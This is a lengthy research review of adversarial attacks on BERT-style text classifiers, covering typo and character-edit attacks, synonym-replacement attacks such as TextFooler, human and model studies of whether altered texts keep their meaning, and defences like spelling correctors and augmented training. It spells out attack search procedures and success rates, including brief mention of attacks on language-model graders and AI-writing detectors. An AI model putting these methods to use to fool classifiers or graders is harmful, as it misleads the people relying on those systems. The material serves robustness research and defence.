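TextBugger inserts spaces rather than letters, and it replaces characters with look-alikes, such as a zero for an "o", or with neighbours on the keyboard. It can also replace the whole word with a near-synonym.

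DeepWordBug first scores each word. One of its scores compares the model's output on the text up to and including the word with its output on the text just before it. Another does the same from the other end:

$$\text{head}(x_i) = F(x_1,\dots,x_i) - F(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

$$\text{tail}(x_i) = F(x_i,\dots,x_n) - F(x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)$$

For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the tail score compares "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant". DeepWordBug can add the two scores, with a weight on the tail score. It then makes a random edit in each of the top-ranked words until it reaches the edit limit. On AG News, with up to 30 character edits, this lowered a recurrent network's accuracy from 90.5% to 24.8%. The same number of edits in randomly chosen words lowered it only to 89.3%.

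TextBugger's black-box version first ranks sentences by how confidently the model gives each one the original label on its own. Within those sentences, it ranks words by how much deleting each one lowers the model's confidence, as TextFooler does. It then tries all its edits on a word and keeps the one that lowers confidence most. Li, Ji and colleagues tested it on older networks and commercial services, and asked people to label 500 unaltered and 500 altered texts. People's labels matched the original ones for 95.5% of the unaltered texts and 94.9% of the altered ones.

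### BERT with one or two typos

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, attacked a BERT sentiment classifier trained on film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Their attack could swap, drop, add or replace only the inner letters of a word, and it had to skip stop words and words of fewer than four letters. These rules draw on psychological studies of how well people read words with jumbled inner letters. The attack tried every possible single edit until the prediction changed or, when allowed two edits, kept the most damaging first edit and searched again.

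| Classifier | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Recurrent network, characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| BERT, word pieces | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

BERT was much more accurate than the word-based network before the attack but much less accurate after it. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to word pieces letting an attacker create more distinct inputs. The comparison between the two recurrent networks is cleaner evidence, because BERT differs from them in many other ways. Of those two, the one that used characters lost far more accuracy. A check of 50 reviews that the model misclassified after the attack altered them found that 48 kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

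Sun and colleagues compared the effect of keyboard typos in words with the largest gradients, words with the smallest gradients and words chosen at random. The gradient at each word piece measures how strongly the model's error responds to changes in that piece. The table shows BERT's accuracy on the same kind of film-review sentences.

| Maximum number of typos | Largest gradient | Smallest gradient | Random word |
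|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.7% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 87.2% | 60.8% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 83.9% | 39.3% |

The first column levels off because the search keeps returning to words it has already misspelled. In the second column, a typo in a word with a small gradient lowered BERT's accuracy by about one percentage point, so misspellings do harm mainly when they hide a word that the prediction depends on, much as deleting the word would.

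Among the kinds of typo, insertions did the least damage, and keyboard slips such as "0wn" for "own" did the most. Sun and colleagues explain that an inserted letter often leaves most of the word's pieces intact, as in "robustnesss". Question answering was more fragile: one typo in the question's highest-gradient word lowered the share of exactly correct answers on SQuAD from 80.4% to 23.6%, and even a typo in the lowest-gradient word lowered it to 41.8%.

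### Later attacks and other languages

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, dropped the rules about inner letters and short words. Their attack, Charmer, measures edits by *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. It works as follows:

1. It puts a space at each position in the text, including the gaps between letters, and records how much this harms the prediction.
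2. It keeps the 20 most sensitive positions and tries every character from the dataset in each, as well as deletion.
3. It makes the most damaging edit and repeats the process until the prediction changes or it reaches the limit, usually ten edits.

To measure harm, Charmer subtracts the score $f_y$ of the correct label from the highest score of any wrong one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max_{\hat y \neq y} f_{\hat y} - f_y$$

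Charmer made BERT misclassify 100% of the film-review sentences with an average of 1.47 character edits, and 100% of MNLI pairs with an average of 1.14 edits to the hypothesis. On AG News it succeeded 98.5% of the time with an average of 3.7 edits. RoBERTa did no better than BERT on MNLI and only slightly better on the other two datasets. TextFooler succeeded 95.2% of the time on the same BERT film-review classifier, but changed 17 characters on average.

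These rates depend on the search. *Evasion Attacks* tested fixed substitutions such as "netw0rk", along with extra spaces and a polite closing phrase, in spam messages classified by DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. None of the few messages shown changed from spam to legitimate. In one spam message that the model had classified as legitimate, the substitutions raised the spam probability from near zero to near one. A person who misspells a word without consulting the model is much less likely to fool it than Charmer is.

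In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) found that pre-training also makes a large difference. They fine-tuned five models to classify the sentiment of tweets. One attack added *diacritics*, the optional marks that show vowels in Arabic. Another replaced letters with similar-looking ones, which may differ by a single dot.

| Model | Pre-training text | Before | Diacritics | Look-alike letters |
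|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | Mostly standard Arabic | 94% | 2% | 0% |
| CaMeLBERT | Classical, standard and dialectal Arabic | 95% | 15% | 17% |
| mBERT | 104 languages | 87% | 45% | 48% |
| XLM-T | Many languages, with tweets | 94% | 65% | 73% |
| MARBERT | Standard and dialectal Arabic, with tweets | 99% | 94% | 86% |

Alajmi and colleagues suggest that MARBERT was the most robust because its pre-training included noisy tweets in mixed scripts. This is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training data. It is also less certain than in the English experiments that the altered texts kept their original labels, because changing diacritics or moving a dot can turn one word into another, and they measured similarity with automatic scores.

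### Correcting the spelling first

If the damage happens when the tokeniser splits the text, one remedy is to correct the text first. Pruthi and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the intended words and placed it in front of BERT. The network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between. Swapping two inner letters doesn't change this representation, so BERT's accuracy under such swaps stayed at 88.3%, the same as without an attack. With all four kinds of edit allowed, one edit lowered accuracy to 75.0%, compared with 45.8% without the corrector. Training BERT on attacked examples instead of using the corrector raised accuracy from 45.8% to only 47.0%.

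The most accurate corrector was not the most protective. One version passed words it did not know to a second, more general corrector, and got 6.9% of words wrong. Another simply replaced unknown words with "a" and got 10.6% wrong, yet BERT was more accurate behind it, at 75.0% against 73.0%. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by *sensitivity*, the average share of an attacker's $n$ edits $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$ that produce distinct inputs for the classifier:

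$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)), \dots, V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right]$$

$W$ is the corrector, $V$ converts its output into the classifier's input, and $\#_u$ counts the distinct results. Replacing unknown words with "a" gave a sensitivity of 11.3%, compared with 14.7% for the more accurate version, so it leaves the attacker with fewer distinct classifier inputs to choose from.

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) allowed one typo in every word, so "the movie was miserable" could become "thae mvie wis misreable". BERT's average accuracy over six tasks fell from 86.2% to 6.6%, and its accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.6% to 0.7%. Putting a typo corrector like Pruthi and colleagues' in front of BERT raised the average to 35.3%. Jones and colleagues instead grouped words that share possible typos and replaced every word with the most common word in its group. This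 reduced the possible misspellings of each sentence to a few distinct inputs, so they could check them all and guarantee an average accuracy of 71.3% against every allowed edit. But BERT could no longer tell some real words apart, and accuracy on clean text fell to 76.1%.

Both defences depend heavily on which edits the attacker may make. Abad Rocamora and colleagues first ran Charmer under rules close to those of the original tests. It succeeded 70.3% of the time against the corrector and 1.0% against the grouped words. When they let it use characters other than lowercase letters, the rates rose to 99.2% and 98.1%. The guarantee never covered such edits, but a real attacker has no reason to avoid them.

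### A representation failure need not be a shortcut

These attacks usually do not change the correct label, so most of the errors they cause are real. But these errors do not show that BERT learned a misleading correlation. A model could base its sentiment judgements on the right words and still fail on "inspird" because it never learned what the misspelling's three word pieces mean together.

The Arabic tweets contained no diacritics before the attack, so AraBERT could not have learned to associate diacritics with labels during fine-tuning. Such an association therefore cannot explain its fall to 2%. The diacritics may still have hidden a word that the model was using as a shortcut, but showing this would require separate evidence.

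Two other results suggest that the problem lies largely in how BERT represents text. *CharBERT* (2020) reports that BERT's performance fell by more than 30% on misspelled test sets, and that the model with added character information lost the least among those compared. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on Charmer's edits, which cut the success rate of one-character attacks from 64.0% to 20.3%. The success rate of TextFooler, which replaces whole words, stayed at 95.2%, so learning to handle typos did not help the model handle replaced words.

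### When the misspelled word is "not"

The distinction is hardest to draw when the typo is in a word that is both meaningful and a known cue. For example, an attacker could change "not" to "nto" in the hypothesis of the earlier contradiction, "The differential will not grow", and the model might then switch to entailment.

The model may handle negation well but fail to recognise "nto", so it treats the hypothesis as "The differential will grow", for which entailment would be right. Or it may predict contradiction whenever "not" appears, whatever the premise, and the typo has removed its cue. The model fails to recognise the misspelling in both cases, but it uses the correct spelling differently. The earlier test for reliance on "not", which keeps the hypothesis and changes the premise, can reveal this difference. The table gives the expected answers for "not" and then "nto", assuming that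 both models handle the rest of the sentence correctly.

| Premise | Correct answer | Model that handles negation | Model with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time | Contradiction | Contradiction → entailment | Contradiction → entailment |
| The bank publishes the differential every month | Neutral | Neutral → neutral | Contradiction → neutral |
| The differential will shrink from now on | Entailment | Entailment → contradiction | Contradiction → contradiction |

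The first row, the only one an attack on a contradiction would test, does not distinguish the models. In the second row, the shortcut causes an error when "not" is spelled correctly, and the typo removes that error. A real model may fall between these extremes, so the comparison needs many pairs. It also needs two controls: the same hypotheses with "not" deleted, and the same hypotheses with a similar typo in another word, such as "gorw" for "grow". If "nto" has the same effect as deleting "not", the model is probably missing the negation. If "gorw" changes the answers just as much, the cause may be a general sensitivity to odd spellings.

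The typo must also leave the word recognisable. Changing one letter turns "not" into "now", and "The differential will now grow" does follow from the first premise. Pruthi and colleagues' rules exclude "not", but Charmer's standard version has no rule against such changes, so in some of its successes on MNLI the model may have correctly answered a new hypothesis. A rule that Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) later used in *Robustness in Both Domains* would suit this test. When they trained the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, they barred edits that create new English words.

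A spelling corrector that changed "nto" back to "not" would restore all three correct answers from the model that handles negation. It would also restore the cue that the model with the shortcut relies on, so that model would again give wrong answers in the second and third rows.

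## Does the altered text keep its meaning?

Replacing a word is more likely than introducing a typo to change the correct answer. When the correct answer changes, a model is right to change its prediction.

Morris and colleagues list several requirements for an altered text, including that it keep its meaning, stay grammatical and not look suspicious. They illustrate these with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" A film review in Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, shows that keeping the correct label is another requirement.

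| Edit | What it damages | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| "a summer's day" → "a winter's day" | Meaning | Grammar |
| "Shall I compare thee" → "Shall I compares thee" | Grammar | Meaning |
| "Shall I compare thee" → "Am I gonna compare thee" | Plausibility, since Shakespeare never wrote "gonna" | Meaning |
| "one of the dullest movies" → "one of the neatest movies" | Meaning of the phrase | Correct label of the review |

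The review in the last row recommends the film to people who have trouble sleeping. TextFooler changed only "dullest", and a RoBERTa classifier switched from negative to positive. Readers rated the altered review 1.0 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), so RoBERTa's new label was wrong even though the change had reversed the meaning of one phrase. In another attack, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT switched from positive to negative, and many readers would probably also consider the altered text negative.

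The purpose of an attack determines which requirements on the altered text matter most. A phishing email has to look natural, or its target will not believe it. An example meant to show that a classifier made a mistake has to keep the same correct label, but its text may look odd.

### Raising the thresholds until people agree

Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of original and altered reviews and asked whether the changes preserved their meaning. Ten people rated each pair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and an average of 4 counted as a pass. TextFooler's attacks on BERT averaged 3.28, and the genetic attack, run on an older network, averaged 2.70.

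LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, also found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples. Some were errors people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Judges asked to tell real MR sentences from altered ones were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler. It searches the same way but rejects replacements that introduce errors LanguageTool can detect. It also raises the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 and requires a sentence similarity of 0.98, measured with a different encoder from TextFooler's. They chose both thresholds by asking people about word pairs and altered texts at different levels of similarity. The average meaning rating rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR, but the attack rarely succeeded any more. The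 last two columns show TFAdjusted's success rate against BERT with one of the similarity rules removed.

| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Without the word rule | Without the sentence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% |

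A better search barely helped. Under the same strict rules, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% of MR sentences and used more than 4,000 queries per text, compared with 27 for TFAdjusted. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar.

The low rates only approximate how often a valid attack exists. Hauser and colleagues object that thresholds set where people agree *on average* also exclude many acceptable replacements with lower scores. The rates for SNLI and MNLI are even harder to interpret because nobody rated those examples.

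Hauser and colleagues found that part of the problem was that TextFooler compared each version with the previous version instead of the original text. When they kept TextFooler's thresholds but compared every version with the original, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Raising the word threshold to 0.7 and the sentence threshold to 0.90 lowered it further, to 11.6% on AG News and 25.2% on Yelp.

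### Rating one replacement at a time

To find out how many successful attacks are valid, Hauser and colleagues asked people to judge individual word replacements. For each of four attacks on BERT, they took 100 replacements and showed each one in a fragment of about 11 words, with the changed word highlighted. Five workers rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the fragment's meaning. A replacement passed if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). The researchers also collected ratings for word pairs without context.

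| Attack | Average rating in context | Acceptable in context | Acceptable without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | 22% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | 21% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | 4% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | 0% |

PWWS did worse when raters could see the context, probably because many of its synonyms fit a different sense of the word.

Most attacks replace several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every replacement passes. Let $q$ be the share of acceptable replacements and $p(i)$ the share of successful attacks that replace exactly $i$ words. If the replacements are independent of one another, the share of valid attacks is

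$$P(\text{valid}) = \sum_i p(i)\, q^{\,i}.$$

For TextFooler, $q = 0.24$, so a one-word attack is valid 24% of the time, a two-word attack 5.8% of the time (0.24 × 0.24), and a three-word attack 1.4% of the time. TextFooler replaced about ten words in an average AG News story, and the formula puts the chance that a ten-word attack is valid at less than one in a million. After weighting by the number of words replaced, Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid, with slightly fewer for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. They base their claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning on these estimates.

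### How far to trust the 96%

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but argue that it makes their estimate too generous. One reason is that most of the attacks choose the final replacement for its similarity to the original, so it tends to be milder than the earlier ones. Suppose the two replacements in an attack have a 14% and a 34% chance of being acceptable. The average is still 24%, but both pass only 4.8% of the time, compared with 5.8% if each had a 24% chance. Hauser and colleagues also expect readers to be less forgiving when a sentence contains several changes.

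Other kinds of dependence would make the estimate too low. In a one-word attack, the only replacement is also the final one, so its chance of passing may be well above 24%. One-word attacks matter to the total because attacks on three or more words can add at most 1.4 percentage points, so most of the 4% must come from attacks on one or two words. Good replacements may also cluster, because some texts use words with many close synonyms and others don't. If each word in a two-word attack has a 24% chance of passing, the chance that both pass could be anywhere from 0% to 24%, depending on how the two outcomes are related. The 24% is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, since it comes from 100 replacements. These uncertainties make the exact figure of 96% unreliable, but they don't change the finding that people reject most of TextFooler's replacements.

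Requiring every replacement to pass has a larger effect on the conclusion. This is a reasonable test of whether the whole meaning survived, but a poor test of whether the model made a mistake, because a review can contain a bad replacement and still be clearly negative. "Neatest" would almost certainly fail as a substitute for "dullest", yet readers had no doubt that the review was negative. The 96% figure therefore does not mean that BERT's new answer was right, or even defensible, in 96% of cases.

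### Why the filters miss bad replacements

Chiang and Lee looked for the cause in the attacks themselves. They classed 20.2% of PWWS's replacements as synonyms in the right sense. Hauser and colleagues' raters accepted similar shares, 13% in context and 21% without it, although the two groups used very different methods.

The other attacks start from even worse lists of candidate words. For each word in a sample that TextFooler had replaced, Chiang and Lee collected the 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, where TextFooler gets its candidates. On average, the 30 words included 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in a wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word, while the remaining 27 or so were none of these. BERT's suggestions contained even fewer synonyms, along with an occasional antonym.

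A filter could still remove bad candidates from a list, so Chiang and Lee tested how well word similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other candidates. They scored the separation from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.980 against antonyms, but only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word it was 0.433, worse than chance, because a form such as "recommends" is usually more similar to "recommend" than a true synonym is. Raising the similarity threshold therefore favours changes of word ending over true synonyms.

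Sentence similarity was no better at separating good replacements from bad ones. Swapping in antonyms lowered the score about as much as swapping in synonyms. Even replacing ten words with random common words left the average similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher, not far below the thresholds many attacks use.

Chiang and Lee also noticed that TFAdjusted often produced ungrammatical word endings, which LanguageTool should have blocked. To test LanguageTool, they took 1,039 news texts in which it found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to a wrong form. It reported only 0.97 errors per text, so some of TFAdjusted's remaining successes are probably invalid too.

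These results depend on WordNet and on a program that predicts which sense of a word is meant, and both make mistakes. A word can be an acceptable replacement even if WordNet doesn't list it as a synonym. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the large group of unlisted words, so their counts may understate how many replacements are acceptable.

### A defence built from similar replacements

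Hauser and colleagues supported their case with a second argument. If the attacks work mainly by giving BERT poor text, then training BERT on similar text should stop many of them. Their defence has two stages:

1. During training, the method uses gradients to find the most important 40% of the words in each text, leaving out stop words. It replaces each one with a random word whose similarity is above 0.5, and trains BERT on both the original and the altered text. To imitate the attacks, it favours less similar words.
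2. When BERT has to classify a text, the method makes eight versions with 40% of the words, again leaving out stop words, replaced at random. It adds up BERT's scores for each label over the eight versions and chooses the label with the highest total.

In the first stage, a candidate $v_i$ for the original word $w$ has the probability

$$p(v_i) = \frac{1 - \cos(w, v_i)}{\sum_j \big(1 - \cos(w, v_j)\big)}.$$

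The table shows how often TextFooler succeeded, with BERT's accuracy on ordinary texts in brackets.

| Version of BERT | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.99% (94.57%) | 90.47% (97.31%) |
| With altered training texts | 52.37% (94.82%) | 29.79% (97.10%) |
| With altered training texts and voting | 3.93% (93.84%) | 4.37% (96.59%) |

The first stage achieves its large effect with only about nine hours of training on Yelp. Generating real attacks during training took 108 hours, and TextFooler still had a success rate of 59.52%, although Hauser and colleagues stopped that training early because they lacked computing power.

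The figures below 5% overstate the protection against a determined attacker. The attack searched for texts that BERT misclassified without the voting step, and the vote then reclassified those texts. An attacker who could query the complete system might find texts that it misclassifies even with the vote. Hauser and colleagues did not test this, though they expect such an attack to remain difficult.

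The defence also provides little evidence about whether the altered texts were valid, because training on similar examples could stop a valid attack just as well as an invalid one. The Yelp result does show that ordinary fine-tuning leaves BERT vulnerable to such replacements, and that BERT can learn to withstand most of them with almost no loss of accuracy.

### What readers make of the whole text

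The best evidence that altered text keeps its meaning comes from studies that ask readers to label it. Jin and colleagues reported 92% agreement on MR, but they used only two judges and attacked an older network. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger test in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, with 378 readers and nine attacks on DistilBERT classifiers for film and business reviews. Each reader saw a mix of original and altered texts of up to 50 words, labelled each one positive or negative, and said whether a computer had altered it. Readers later compared some altered texts with their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had survived.

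| Texts | Readers chose the correct label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers gave 28% of the altered texts a different label from the original. But readers also disagreed with the dataset's labels on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

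The differences between attacks matter more than the average. Readers labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as the originals, and the small gap could easily be due to chance. They found most of these texts suspicious, but DistilBERT's misclassifications of them were usually real mistakes. BAE and CLARE produced less suspicious texts, but readers identified the correct label little more often than if they had guessed. Both attacks take their words from a language model, and these words can fit the sentence but reverse its verdict. In many of their apparent successes, the classifier was probably right to change its answer.

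Replacing more words had no measurable effect on whether readers chose the correct label, but it made the texts less clear and more suspicious. In Hauser and colleagues' formula, by contrast, validity falls steeply with each additional replacement. The two findings are compatible because a review's sentiment can stay the same after many small changes of meaning.

These results cover only sentiment, where a text often contains several clues to the right answer. In earlier tests of TextFooler and BERT-Attack, people's labels changed more often on NLI than on sentiment, so TextFooler's good result on reviews does not carry over to SNLI or MNLI.

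### Can people write better attacks?

People might find valid replacements that the algorithms miss. Mozes and colleagues trained 43 crowd workers to attack a RoBERTa classifier by changing single words in IMDB reviews. The workers saw which words mattered most to the model and how each change affected its confidence. They fooled the model on 86% of reviews when they could ignore meaning and grammar, and on 48.8% of 170 reviews when they were told to preserve both.

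Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the altered texts. Only 58% of the successful human-written attacks kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler, 86% for the genetic attack and 82% for BAE. The human-written texts were about as natural as the others. The sentiment percentages exclude texts whose average rating was exactly in the middle of the scale, so they may be somewhat too high.

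BAE did much better here than with Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers, who labelled only 55% of its texts correctly. Text length may explain much of the difference. BAE leaves many sentences of a full IMDB review unchanged, while in a text of 50 words or fewer, one reversed adjective can change the label a reader chooses.

People's one clear advantage was efficiency. Their successful, sentiment-preserving attacks took an average of 10.9 queries, compared with 515 for TextFooler. A follow-up, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022), found that people also chose words closer in meaning to the originals than TextFooler did, and relied much less on rare words. Just over a quarter of the reviews yielded a human-written attack that fooled RoBERTa and kept the sentiment. Real errors of this kind exist, and people can find them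 without an algorithm that tries thousands of strange synonyms.

### How the question shapes the answer

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers asked and what they showed to raters. Four studies asked whether TextFooler preserves meaning. Converting their average ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 makes them roughly comparable:

- Jin and colleagues asked whether two whole sentences were similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. The average on MR was 0.91.
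- Morris and colleagues highlighted the differences between two passages and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning. The average on MR was 0.59.
- Dyrmishi and colleagues showed both texts and asked whether the altered one preserved the meaning of the original. The average was 0.49.
- Hauser and colleagues showed a short fragment with the changed word highlighted. The average was 0.41.

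The wording may not explain the whole gap, since the studies also differ in their texts, target models and raters, but there are good reasons to think it explains much of it. Two sentences that share most of their words look similar even if the one word that differs reverses the meaning. Morris and colleagues warn that a ready-made "semantic similarity" form on the crowdsourcing site they used favours synonym attacks for this reason. Hauser and colleagues add that raters may not look for the changes at all in long documents.

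People can also misread a precise question. In Hauser and colleagues' first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. They seem to have judged whether both words fit the same context, so the researchers had to add a note explaining how this differs from having the same meaning. When raters see only a short fragment, such as 11 words, they cannot tell whether the rest of the review makes its verdict clear.

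Jin and colleagues' favourable result and Hauser and colleagues' unfavourable one can both be right, because TextFooler usually preserves the sentiment of a review while damaging the meaning of individual phrases. Its successes on reviews are good evidence that BERT-style models make mistakes, but weak evidence that they fail when words are replaced with true synonyms.

### Language models as judges

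Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models as judges. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) relied on two people to judge whether the altered texts kept their labels, and used GPT-4 alongside them only to rate grammar, understandability and how noticeable the changes were.

More recent work relies more on models to judge meaning. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), which covers attacks on language models that grade text, uses GPT-5 to score how well each edit preserved meaning, from −1 to 1. Formatting changes, such as bullet points, scored 1.000, edits that changed the emotional tone scored 0.887, and edits that added an appeal to authority scored 0.717. The scores at least distinguish rearranging a text from changing its content, which the older sentence encoders did poorly.

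Researchers still use the older checks. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which studies attacks on automated peer review, reports similarity scores above 0.98 for TextFooler and BERT-Attack and treats them as evidence that the altered papers kept their meaning. TextFooler had changed about 8% of the words and BERT-Attack about 14%. Chiang and Lee's results suggest that such scores can stay high even when some of the changes are wrong.

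A model used as a judge must also be asked a precise question. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) evaluates rewrites meant to fool detectors of AI writing. GPT-4o's average ratings for the different kinds of rewrite ranged from 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5, and three people checked 300 pairs. The paper concludes that at least 92% of the rewrites stayed fluent and on topic. That standard may be enough for testing a detector, because the correct label depends on who wrote the text, but it would not be enough for testing a sentiment classifier, because a review can change from praise to complaint and stay on topic.

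## Edits that change the meaning but not the prediction

The attacks so far look for edits that change the prediction but not the correct answer. A model can also fail the other way round, by keeping its answer after an edit has made a different answer correct. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call the first kind of error *fickle* and the second *obstinate*. Let $f$ be the model, $\mathcal{O}$ the function that gives the correct label, $x$ a text the model gets right and $x'$ the edited text:

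$$\text{fickle: } f(x') \neq f(x),\ \mathcal{O}(x') = \mathcal{O}(x) \qquad \text{obstinate: } f(x') = f(x),\ \mathcal{O}(x') \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$$

Their BERT model for spotting duplicate questions made both errors on one pair. The first question was "What's the difference between analog and digital system?", and the second asked for the main difference between digital and analog. BERT correctly answered "duplicate" with 92.2% confidence. Changing "digital" to "digitized" in the first question switched the answer to "not duplicate", which is a fickle error. Changing "difference" to "sameness" instead left the answer at "duplicate" and raised the confidence to 97.6%, which is an obstinate error.

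### What an unchanged answer reveals

Obstinate errors bear directly on shortcuts. Suppose a model's answer depends only on certain cues in the text, $c(x)$. Then

$$c(x') = c(x) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x),$$

so any edit that leaves the cues in place also leaves the answer in place, whatever it does to the meaning. If BERT judges entailment by word overlap, for instance, it should miss swaps of subject and object, as it did on HANS. A shortcut predicts fickle errors only when an edit happens to add or remove the cue.

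A prediction that wrongly stays the same after an edit does not by itself show that BERT used a shortcut. BERT may have kept predicting "duplicate" because it never learned what "sameness" means. Researchers still have to find the cue that kept the prediction unchanged and show that it is spurious.

### Revised reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to make edits of this kind. For IMDB, workers revised each review to fit the opposite label, keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, along with the wording around it. For SNLI, workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis, once for each of the other two labels. One premise describes a girl with a tennis ball in her left pocket, and its hypothesis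 is that the ball is in her pocket. Deleting the pocket from the premise changes the correct label from entailment to neutral. Other workers checked the new SNLI labels.

The table shows BERT's accuracy on the original and revised SNLI pairs.

| BERT's training data | Original pairs | Revised hypotheses | Revised premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original pairs | 72.2% | 59.5% | 39.7% |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 66.1% | 44.6% |
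| 8,300 pairs, original and revised | 73.5% | 69.6% | 64.6% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 74.3% | 54.3% |

With ordinary training data, BERT lost more than 30 points on revised premises. These pairs are the sharper test, because the hypothesis, where SNLI's best-known clues are, stays the same while the correct label changes. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis must give one answer to an original pair and both of its revisions. If it gets a share $a$ of the originals right, it gets every revision of those wrong. For each remaining original, exactly one of the two revisions has the label it predicts. Its accuracy on revised premises is therefore

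$$\frac{1 - a}{2}.$$

Kaushik and colleagues' recurrent network, trained only on hypotheses, scored 69.0% on the original examples. The formula gives an accuracy of 15.5% on the revised premises, and the measured accuracy was 15.4%. BERT scored far higher, at 54.3%, so it did use the premise, but its drop in accuracy is consistent with also relying on clues in the hypothesis.

The revised pairs may also be harder, since even BERT models trained only on revised premises reached 66.3% on them. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because replacing most of the 8,300 original training pairs with revised ones raised accuracy on revised premises by 20 points. NLI also has three labels, so in some of these mistakes BERT may have switched to another wrong label instead of keeping its original prediction.

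On sentiment, BERT held up much better. Trained on 1,707 original reviews, it scored 87.4% on original reviews and 82.2% on revised ones, while a linear classifier that counts words fell from 80.0% to 51.0%, about chance. The linear classifier had learned to treat "romantic" as positive and "horror" as negative, and the workers had left such words unchanged. When Kaushik and colleagues removed from the training reviews every passage that workers had edited, the linear classifier still scored 57.8% on complete original reviews, but BERT scored 49.2%, so it apparently learned nothing useful about sentiment from the remaining text.

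### Contrast sets

Dataset experts can write such edits by hand. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) edited test items in ten datasets, usually so that a different label became correct. In one item, a complaint that school uniforms emphasise social divisions counts against the claim that the uniforms should be worn. Changing "worn" to "banned" in the claim means the complaint now supports it. An original and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a model's *contrast consistency* is the share of sets in which it gets every item right.

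| Task | Model | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: sentiment | BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM: does an opinion support a claim? | RoBERTa | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | RoBERTa | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |

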